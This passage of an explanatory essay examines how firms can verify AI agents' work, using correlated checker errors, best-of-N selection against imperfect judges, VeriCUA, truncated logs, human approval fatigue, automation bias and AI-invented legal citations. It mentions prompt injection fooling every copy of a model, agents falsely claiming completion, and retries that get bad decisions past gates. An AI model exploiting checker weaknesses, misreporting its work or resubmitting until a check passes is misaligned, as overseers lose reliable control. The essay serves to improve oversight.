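More generally, let *p* be the share of decisions that are bad, *g* the share of good decisions that pass, and *b* the share of bad decisions that pass. The share of passed decisions that are bad is

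*p* × *b* / (*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *g*)

This checker is less accurate than the agent. It gets about 58 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, counting the good ones it holds, while the agent gets 50 wrong. But it still removes four-fifths of the bad decisions, so a checker can be useful without being more reliable than the agent, as long as it makes different mistakes. If it missed every mistake the agent made, it would pass all 50 bad decisions and hold some good ones, and the share of bad decisions among those passed would rise slightly, from 5% to about 5.2%.

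The same applies to a second checker. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, it passes two of the remaining 10 bad decisions and about 857 of the good ones, so about 0.23% of the approved decisions are bad. If it misses the same bad decisions as the first, it passes all 10, and the share stays at about 1.1%.

A pass is weaker evidence that an answer is good when the problem is harder. If 950 of an agent's 1,000 answers to a difficult problem are bad, the same checker passes 190 of them and about 48 of the 50 good ones, so about 80% of what it passes is bad. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes this as a trap for AI systems that generate possible discoveries and keep whatever a checker accepts. Once the system has found the easy discoveries, good new ones become rare, and a checker with the same rate of false passes then accepts more bad results than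 good ones.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His machine carries each signal on a bundle of wires, runs each step on many copies of the same part, and repeatedly takes majority votes among small groups of wires so that errors don't build up. If the parts fail independently and rarely enough, a designer can make a wrong result as unlikely as desired by adding copies. For example, if three parts are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is wrong about 0.7% of the time.

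Schneier and Raghavan, who proposed the trilemma between fast, smart and secure agents, say nobody can do this with AI agents. Their account of prompt injection suggests why. A planted instruction exploits the way language models read text, so it can mislead every copy of a model that reads the same invoice. If it does, a majority vote among the copies would confirm the attacker's choice.

This objection doesn't contradict von Neumann's proof, which assumes that failures are independent. It is a good objection to using three copies of one model, but a weaker one to using a checker that never sees the supplier's text. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often separate checkers fail on the same decision, which researchers can measure.

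In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Students at two American universities, who did not work together, wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million test inputs. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

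A later analysis by the same researchers and Susan Brilliant found that some of the students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Having different people write the programs is therefore not enough to make them fail independently, because the difficulty of the problem can also make them fail together.

### How often language models make the same mistake

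Language models have more in common than those students did, since their makers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models share more errors than weak ones. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between the models.

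Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this does to a pair of checkers. If the checkers pass shares *b*₁ and *b*₂ of the bad items, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both pass is

*b*₁ × *b*₂ + *r* × √(*b*₁ × (1 − *b*₁) × *b*₂ × (1 − *b*₂))

If two checkers each pass 20% of bad decisions, the chance that both pass the same bad decision is 4% plus *r* times 16%, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Of the firm's 50 bad decisions, 2 get past both checkers if the errors are independent (*r* = 0), and 10 do if they are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1).

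Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available weights on true and false claims. They used the models' answers and trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between models' errors averaged 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, 4.9 and 4.1 bad decisions, respectively, would get past both checkers in the firm's example. A second checker would therefore stop between half and three-fifths of the bad decisions that the first one missed, which is useful but well short of the four-fifths it would stop if their errors were independent.

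Buying the second checker from a different company would catch less than one additional bad decision per 1,000. The firm would gain more from better checkers. If each passed 15% of bad decisions instead of 20%, only 3.4 would get past both, even at the higher correlation. The experiment also found little benefit from pairing models from different families. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type of classifier, same-family pairs did better. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm can't assume its pair is typical. The models were also judging fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's work.

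Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. By the standard formula, *k* judges with an average correlation of *r* count as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges like them could not raise the total above about 2.6.

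The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently.

But models also make the same mistakes on questions with clearer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

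Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. Those correlations can miss a cause that affects every model at once. But errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and 17 problems is a small number.

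These results are stronger evidence against voting than against a gate that requires every checker to pass a decision. Weak judges can outvote the best one, whereas adding a checker to a gate can't let through a bad decision that another checker has held. However, each added checker may hold more good decisions.

### When the checker picks the winner

Instead of drafting one recommendation, the agent could draft 100 and submit the one that the checker scores highest. That draft may be the best one or the one that the checker overrates most.

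Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work this out for a simple case. Suppose the true quality of the drafts and the checker's scores both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *r* is the correlation between them. Let *M* be the average highest score among *N* drafts. The expected true quality of the winner is then

*r* × *M*

This holds because true quality equals *r* times the checker's score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing by score doesn't select for the remainder, so it averages zero among the winners.

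For 100 drafts, the winner's score *M* is about 2.5. If *r* is 0.5, the winner's true quality averages about 1.25, so the checker overrates it by about 1.25. With 1,000 drafts, the score rises to about 3.2 and the true quality to about 1.6. In this model, choosing among more drafts still produces a better winner, but the checker overrates it by more.

An automated checker can also do harm if it has a flaw that gives some bad drafts high scores. Reddy and Karmakar simulated this with short arithmetic programs, each meant to reproduce eight examples. One checker ran the programs. The other had learned to predict their scores from superficial features, such as which operations they contained. When the first checker chose among 2,048 candidates, the winner matched 83% of the examples on average, up from 8% for a single candidate. With the second checker, the winner's predicted score kept rising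 as the number of candidates grew, but the share of examples it actually matched peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 10%.

A larger test, with criteria set in advance, contradicted some of the predictions. The weak checker's results levelled off instead of collapsing, and a stronger checker's results kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. The formula was also inaccurate outside its simple case. It predicted the weak checker would achieve about 50% of what running the programs achieved, but the actual figure was 32%.

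They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write up to 48 solutions to each of several programming problems, and another copy of Haiku judged the code without running it. With two solutions to choose from, its choices scored 84% as high as choices made by running the tests would have. With 32 solutions, this fell to 73%. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, the figure went from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. The better checker's choices therefore worsened less as the number of solutions grew, at least on these fairly easy problems.

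A weak judge can badly overrate a program even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. On 13% of the problems where the solutions differed in quality, Haiku's ordinary attempts included a program that passed at most a fifth of the tests but that the weak judge scored at least 0.8 out of 1. When Reddy and Karmakar told a model to write subtly wrong code, most of what it wrote was correct. Picking the most overrated of 32 honest attempts produced a much larger error than that instruction did.

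Retrying creates a similar problem at a pass-or-hold gate. If a checker has an independent 20% chance of passing a bad decision on each run, an agent that can submit it up to ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through. The firm should limit retries and count earlier holds against a decision.

### Checking what the agent actually did

A checker can also become more independent of the agent by using different evidence. Agents that operate computers often report that they have finished when they haven't, and a judge that sees only the agent's account or its final screen may accept that report. The checker in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) inspects the machine after the agent has stopped.

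VeriCUA inspects the application and its files, then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements. For each requirement, it selects what to examine, such as a screenshot, a saved file or a database, but it can't change anything. The agent's claim of success doesn't count as evidence. Ordinary code combines the findings. When the machine is still accessible, the code marks a requirement as met if a reading of stored data confirms it, and as unmet if two separate checks refute it. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, VeriCUA abstains.

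The table compares VeriCUA with a judge that looked once at the final screen. Accuracy and false passes are measured against each benchmark's official result, and an abstention counts as a hold.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, single look | Accuracy, VeriCUA | Bad runs passed, single look | Bad runs passed, VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained | VeriCUA accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% | 95.1% |
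| OSWorld (desktop software) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% | 91.6% |

The agent and both checkers ran on the same Google model, so VeriCUA's advantage came from what it examined and how it weighed the evidence. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The single-look judge passed the run, while VeriCUA found the extra files. Combining repeated checks of the same kind helped only modestly. Adding a check that looked at images raised agreement with the official results to 87%, and images helped even with the same number of checks.

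A pass was less reliable than these accuracy figures suggest. On OSWorld, the agent completed only 44% of its tasks, so about 20% of the runs that VeriCUA passed (28 runs) had failed according to the benchmark. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of these false passes to errors in the benchmark, which would lower the share to about 7%.

Each check on a phone took about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a checking script that the model wrote in advance. Checking recorded runs took between 150,000 and 378,000 tokens. Using that many tokens could be worthwhile to check a supply contract, but hardly to check a small order such as a box of gloves.

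### When part of the record is missing

Checkers often see much less than VeriCUA does. A firm may give them a shortened history, or a second agent's result without the steps that produced it. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested whether checkers still reach correct verdicts when given a reduced record of the same run.

Seven models judged about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, first from the full record and then with parts of the record condensed or hidden. The models lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when several steps were bundled into one, 30.9% when only the result of a second agent's work was shown, and 20.3% when a marker replaced part of the earlier history. A real system might use a written summary instead of a marker, so the last figure could be higher or lower in practice.

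A lost verdict could be a wrong answer or no usable answer, and the balance depended on how the model checked. When steps were bundled, models that judged directly gave wrong verdicts in 15.8% of the cases they had previously got right, and almost never failed to answer. Models that had to cite evidence and say whether it was sufficient gave wrong verdicts in 10.6% of such cases and no verdict in 24.0%. The second method fails more often overall, but it is probably safer at a gate that holds anything without a clear pass, because missing evidence more often leads to a hold than to a wrong verdict.

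Restoring the missing record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but spoiled 5.2% of the verdicts that had not been lost. Part of the recovery may be chance, because in a smaller test, asking again without new evidence recovered 23% to 33%, while restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. A firm should therefore keep the full log, including the logs of any agents that did part of the work, and let the checker read it.

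### Accepting more false holds

A firm can make a checker stricter by requiring stronger evidence for a pass. This *one-sided checking* reduces false passes but increases false holds. Suppose a stricter version of the original checker passes only 70% of good decisions and 2% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, it passes one bad decision instead of 10, so about 0.15% of the passed decisions are bad. It also holds 285 good decisions instead of about 48.

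If each false hold costs $50, the stricter setting's extra holds cost about $11,900 and stop nine more bad decisions. By the expected-cost rule, the stricter setting is worth using if a bad decision costs more than about $1,320. It may suit supply contracts, if someone has time to deal with the held decisions and a delay does no serious harm.

On scientific software, VeriCUA passed fewer bad runs than a script the model wrote in advance (5.4% compared with 21.7%), but it held back more good ones (40% compared with 27.5%).

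*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar name for a method with a different priority. The method first limits false holds, to 5% for example, and then rejects as many bad answers as it can. This makes sense in research, where a good answer may be rare and an expert will read whatever passes. A firm approving payments usually has more to lose from a false pass than from a false hold.

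Their method, OSVerify, could serve either purpose. One model searches a solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts. Another model judges separately whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On university competition problems, with false rejections limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of wrong solutions. Having the same model vote repeatedly on whole solutions rejected 38.4%, and adding more votes helped little. On research problems, OSVerify rejected 58.0% and repeated voting rejected 35.9%.

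The 5% limit on false holds may not carry over to new work. It allowed at most two wrong rejections among the 50 correct solutions in the competition set, and one among the 35 in the research set. A firm would have to set the threshold using its own past decisions and test it on different decisions.

Repeated approval by AI models can be weak evidence that a proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft number theory proof about the Manin constant. OSVerify then found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had independently had a 20% chance of missing the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been about four in a billion. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose the example, so the example doesn't show how often this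 happens, but it suggests that how a model searches can matter more than which model it is.

### Testing a checker before relying on it

Overall accuracy is a poor test of a checker, because one that passed everything would be 95% accurate if 5% of decisions were bad. The firm needs to know what share of its own agent's bad decisions the checker passes. If the checker stops all of 300 independent bad decisions, the 95% upper bound on that share is about 1%. At a 5% error rate, collecting 300 bad decisions would take about 6,000 ordinary decisions. Planting errors is faster, but it tests only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

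If the firm uses two checkers, it should count the bad decisions that both pass. If one checker passes 40 of 200 bad decisions and adding a second reduces this to 35, the second adds little, whoever made it. The firm should also compare what the checker catches with what the ordinary code already in place blocks, since catching a payment to an unknown account adds nothing if the bank tool would have refused it.

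The test should match the way the firm will use the checker. If the agent will choose among 100 drafts or try again after a hold, the firm should measure the decisions that process produces. The checker should receive the same record, shortened or complete, that it will receive in use. Somebody who can study the verdicts and try again should add text to some of the test invoices to mislead both the agent and the checker.

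Without needing to know the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues could detect some of the errors that two checkers share. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two checkers both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were false, and the test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It misses every case in which both checkers consistently prefer the false claim, so a pair that passes may still share errors.

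The other tests require knowing which decisions were bad. Bank records and suppliers' complaints eventually show this for most payments. For the choice between X and Y, the closest substitute is an experienced buyer's opinion, so a test would mainly measure how often the checker agrees with the buyer.

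## Whether people can supply the checking

If the best test of an automated checker is whether it agrees with an experienced buyer, the firm still needs experienced buyers with time to review the agent's work. An agent can draft 100 supplier recommendations overnight, but a buyer who spent two days on each would need most of a working year to review them. Some economists think this mismatch will limit the value of agents more than the models' abilities will.

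### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce resource in an economy full of agents is people's capacity to verify. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) They order all tasks from the easiest to automate, *i* = 0, to the hardest, *i* = 1, and assign each one two costs.

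The cost to automate a task is *i* / *K*, where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge that agents can draw on. The cost to verify it is

*w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is the time before anyone finds out whether the result was good. A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because somebody is answerable for the decision until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some of what others must wait to learn.

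A firm gives a task to an agent when automating it costs less than the wage *w*. People can afford to check the result when verifying it costs less than a budget *B*, the most anyone will pay for the check. Matching invoices meets both conditions, but choosing a pump supplier may meet only the first, which would put it in what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone.

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. Suppose agents can cheaply do the easiest 40% of tasks, and people can afford to check half of the tasks at every level of difficulty. The gap is then 20% of all tasks. If *K* doubles, agents can cheaply do 80% of tasks, and the gap doubles to 40%.

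In this example, the gap rises from −10 to +30 percentage points. It starts negative, even though a fifth of all tasks are already in the risk zone, because tasks that people can check but agents can't do cheaply more than offset them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the unchecked share is what drives the risk.

A firm may rationally leave an agent's work unchecked because it pays the full cost of checking but often bears only part of the loss from a mistake. In the earlier example, a buyer's two-day review cost €800 and prevented, on average, one-twentieth of the loss from a bad supplier. If a bad supplier does €20,000 of damage, the review prevents an average of €1,000 of it and is worth doing. But if €12,000 of the damage falls on customers whose pumps leak, the review saves the firm only €400, so the firm skips it. Catalini and colleagues propose making firms liable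 for such losses, so that firms would be willing to spend more on checking.

The model also predicts that checkers will become scarcer. People gain experience by doing routine work or practising, and lose it at a steady rate. If half of the routine work goes to agents and nobody practises instead, the stock of experience eventually halves, and the cost to verify doubles if wages stay fixed. If wages rise as experts become scarce, checking costs even more.

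Catalini and colleagues assume most of this rather than measure it. They take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of *K* as given, and their charts show illustrative paths. The widening gap follows largely from assuming that computing power can grow without limit while human experience can't. They do cite data for one link in the argument. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests fewer people are learning by doing routine work, but it doesn't show that firms have worse checkers. In their simplified model, Catalini and colleagues also assume that checking adds nothing to a checker's experience, which seems too pessimistic.

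### Bigger tasks and limited attention

Liang divides human effort into specifying what is wanted, breaking up the task, inspecting the output and correcting errors. A decision is *novel* if the agent can't predict what its principal would want. In Liang's model, if a fixed share of decisions is novel, however small that share, all of this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better agent reduces the effort per decision, but the effort still grows in proportion to the task.

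Liang's simulations measure effort in units, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. Supervising took people about 0.38 units per decision when 10% of decisions were novel, and about 1.99 when 80% were. Liang fixed inspection at 0.05 units in both cases, so the increase came from specifying more decisions and correcting more mistakes. The simulations therefore show that novelty increases the total effort of supervision, but not that it makes inspection harder.

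These numbers follow from parameters that Liang chose, and Liang states exceptions to the model. If a program or proof kernel can check the output, people hardly need to inspect it. An agent that learned its principal's wishes during the task could also make effort grow much more slowly than the task. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

Someone who can inspect only a few items can still choose them well. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates how much a cheap screen can help. Suppose *K* now stands for the number of items screened, *B* for the number a person can verify, and *p* for the share worth verifying. *J* measures, in bits, how much the screening score reveals about whether an item is worth verifying. The share of verified items that turn out to be worth it can't exceed about

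*p* + 0.59 × √(*J* × *K* / *B*)

If 1% of 10,000 payments are bad, a clerk who verifies 100 at random will find one bad payment on average. With a very weak screen, where *J* is 0.001 bits, the formula gives an upper limit of about 20, though the true figure may be far lower. When people can verify only a tiny fraction of the items, a screen helps greatly only if it gives a few items exceptionally high scores. Screening four times as many payments at most doubles the formula's second term.

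You's analysis assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen. A fraudster who knew how it worked would make a forged invoice look ordinary, so the clerk would never see it.

### Approving one request after another

In these models, a person either does a check or doesn't, but people often approve things without looking closely. Coding agents can ask for permission before each command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them.

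To find out how carefully people read permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

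The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomly assigned how many requests came before the dangerous one, so people in long sessions may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue. The company also published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with a model that checks each command, and that model blocked 89% of the same commands.

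Even if the true figure for people at work were twice as high, asking them to approve every command would protect them poorly. Suppose a developer's time costs €60 an hour and each request takes ten seconds to read, which costs about 17 cents. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the developer catches 13.6% of those, reading the requests saves money only when a dangerous command would cost more than about €1,200. At the 5% rate, the threshold is about €3,300.

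Many users have decided that reading every request isn't worth their time. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on AI that covered judging its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations were all sound, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%.

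The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone, because it had no group working without AI. But training and medical knowledge didn't stop wrong advice from lowering their scores. In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Experience makes people better checkers, as Catalini and colleagues assume, but even experts often accepted a bad suggestion.

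How well people check also depends on the design of the task. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for images. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error meant extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

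A firm could easily repeat this mistake with its purchasing agent. If a clerk has nothing more to do after approving a payment, but has to phone the supplier and write a report after rejecting one, the firm is rewarding approval.

### Reading code that an agent wrote

Software firms depend heavily on human review, and Anthropic, as described earlier, has a person review agents' code before merging it. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers kept fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and tidying its output. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code.

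Those developers look like careful reviewers, but they were working on their own projects with the tools of early 2025, which wrote much less code at a time than agents do now. Miku Watanabe and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent's work reaches other people, using 567 changes that developers had made with Claude Code and submitted to 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of the changes, and merged 54.9% of those accepted without further modification.

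So maintainers rejected or modified more than half of the changes, whereas 97% of permission requests were approved. But neither study planted known faults in the code, so neither shows what share of faults reviewers catch. A maintainer might reject one change for its style and miss a security hole in the next.

Removing one check can also increase the load on another. Anthropic reports that business customers who let the model approve commands submit about 25% more code changes. This may be because keen users adopted the feature first, but if the feature does cause the increase, people have about 25% more changes to check at the final review.

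### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act already requires human verification for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the technology's main uses, where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

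The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered the official record that July, amended *Article 113* so that the requirements for this category of high-risk system apply from 2 December 2027. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

As with two automated checkers, a second person adds little if both make the same mistakes. The Act's requirement that the two people verify a match "separately" is therefore important, but its preamble suggests that automatic log entries recording both verifications could be enough. Those entries would show that two people approved the match, but would give little evidence of how carefully either checked it.

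In a simulated cockpit study in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction and to miss a problem that the automation didn't report. Training people about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. The limited effect of training is a warning about another requirement in *Article 14* of the Act, that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on the companies that supply the systems and neglects other causes of the bias, including design and context.

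Matching strangers' faces is also hard. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on software that screened passport applications for fraud by picking out similar faces from a large database. A person then had to decide whether any of those faces showed the applicant. Students were wrong more than half the time on adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so the Act's requirement for competence and training may matter more than its requirement for two people.

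### Invented cases in court

Courts have long expected lawyers to check what they cite. In 2023 a New York judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Some courts have since made the duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an amendment to one set of court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

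Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of such cases. It held 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

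The quarterly count fell over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, but that covers less than eight weeks, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The count shows that hundreds of lawyers filed material they can't have checked properly, despite a professional duty to check and the risk of a fine. It can't show what share of lawyers comply, partly because it leaves out fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side looked up. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

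Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, either. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

The number of filings with invented cases that reach court could stay the same even if lawyers checked much less carefully. If 5% of 100,000 filings written with AI contain an invented case before lawyers check them, and lawyers catch 90% of those, 500 reach the court. If better software cuts the rate to 1%, but lawyers come to trust it and catch only half, 500 still reach the court. The number could also fall whether lawyers were checking more, the same amount or less.

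The count also consists mostly of invented cases, which are the easiest error to catch. Software can compare citations with a database of more than 18 million, so a lawyer can find most invented cases without reading anything. Hicks points out that this check doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument, which takes careful reading, or whether the argument helps the client, which takes a lawyer who knows the client. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of the law. As invented cases become rarer, the remaining errors will take more of a lawyer's time.

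### Fewer requests, with better evidence

Those who think people can still supply the checking reply that most of these failures come from badly designed checks. The simplest change is to ask less often. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% suggests this would help, but even 17% is very low, so fewer requests alone wouldn't make people good reviewers. *When Should Users Check?* found that 48 participants finished tasks about 14% faster when an agent asked for confirmation at well-chosen points instead of only at the end. That is good evidence that well-timed requests save time, but it doesn't show that participants caught dangerous actions more often.

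Better evidence helps reviewers if it makes the answer easier to check. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. For a payment, the firm should show the clerk the old and new account numbers side by side and leave out the agent's paragraph about why the change is legitimate.

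### Reviewing plans

Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans. But a user may reject a plan because it isn't what they had in mind, so the figures don't show that reviewing plans catches more harm.

Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) tested plan review more directly in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making card payments, with different degrees of involvement in planning and execution. The agent did well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people tended to trust plans that merely looked plausible.

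Approving a plan protects the firm only if the agent then follows it. A person would have to watch every step to ensure that, but ordinary code can do it instead. CapLite, for example, blocks any change that wasn't on the list the planner committed to. The buyer could then spend ten minutes reviewing one plan instead of ten seconds on each of 60 requests.

### Planting errors

People also miss things because they rarely find anything. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In experiments published in 2007, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert through long stretches when targets were rare. Airport security similarly uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

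These experiments support planting errors for reviewers of AI agents, but they tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a contract. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study don't show whether planted errors would help these reviewers, because each tester saw only one and the study measured alertness without trying to improve it. A firm could test this itself by planting bad invoices in the work of half its clerks, telling them straight away when they missed one, and later comparing how many new bad invoices each group caught. It would have to make sure no planted invoice got paid, and count how many genuine invoices each group wrongly held.

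Screening could help in the same way. In the example at the start, clerks who reviewed only the stopped payments would find a bad one nearly a third of the time, instead of once in 100, which should keep them more alert. The firm would still need to plant errors among the payments that passed, or check a random sample of those payments, to find out what the screen misses.

Planting errors works for invoices because the firm knows which ones it forged. With pump suppliers, the firm could plant a recommendation for Z, which was worse than Y on every recorded point, and see whether the buyer objects. It can't plant a wrong choice between X and Y, because nobody knows which is wrong.

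## What it means to verify the intended outcome

If nobody knows whether X or Y is the wrong choice, it isn't clear what a firm would mean by saying it had verified an order to either one. People use the word for at least five different findings:

1. The action happened as the agent reported it.
2. The action met the specification.
3. The specification expressed what the principal wanted.
4. The wanted effect followed.
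5. The decision was sound, given what the agent knew or could easily have found out.

Any of these can be true while others are false. An agent might place an order that follows every rule, report it truthfully, and still buy housings the factory doesn't need. The evidence available for the purchasing agent depends on the kind of decision.

| Finding | Paying an invoice | Ordering housings from Y |
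|---|---|---|
| The action happened as reported | The bank statement shows the payment | Y's order confirmation shows the order |
| It met the specification | Code compares the amount, account and purchase order | Code checks the price cap, approved list and quotations |
| The specification expressed what the firm wanted | Nearly always, after years of use | Only partly, if nobody wrote down what a week's delay costs |
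| The wanted effect followed | The supplier confirms within days that it has the money | Delivery takes four weeks to judge, and durability ten years |
| The decision was sound | This follows almost entirely from the matching records | Somebody has to weigh the quotations as they stood that day |

### Building the right product

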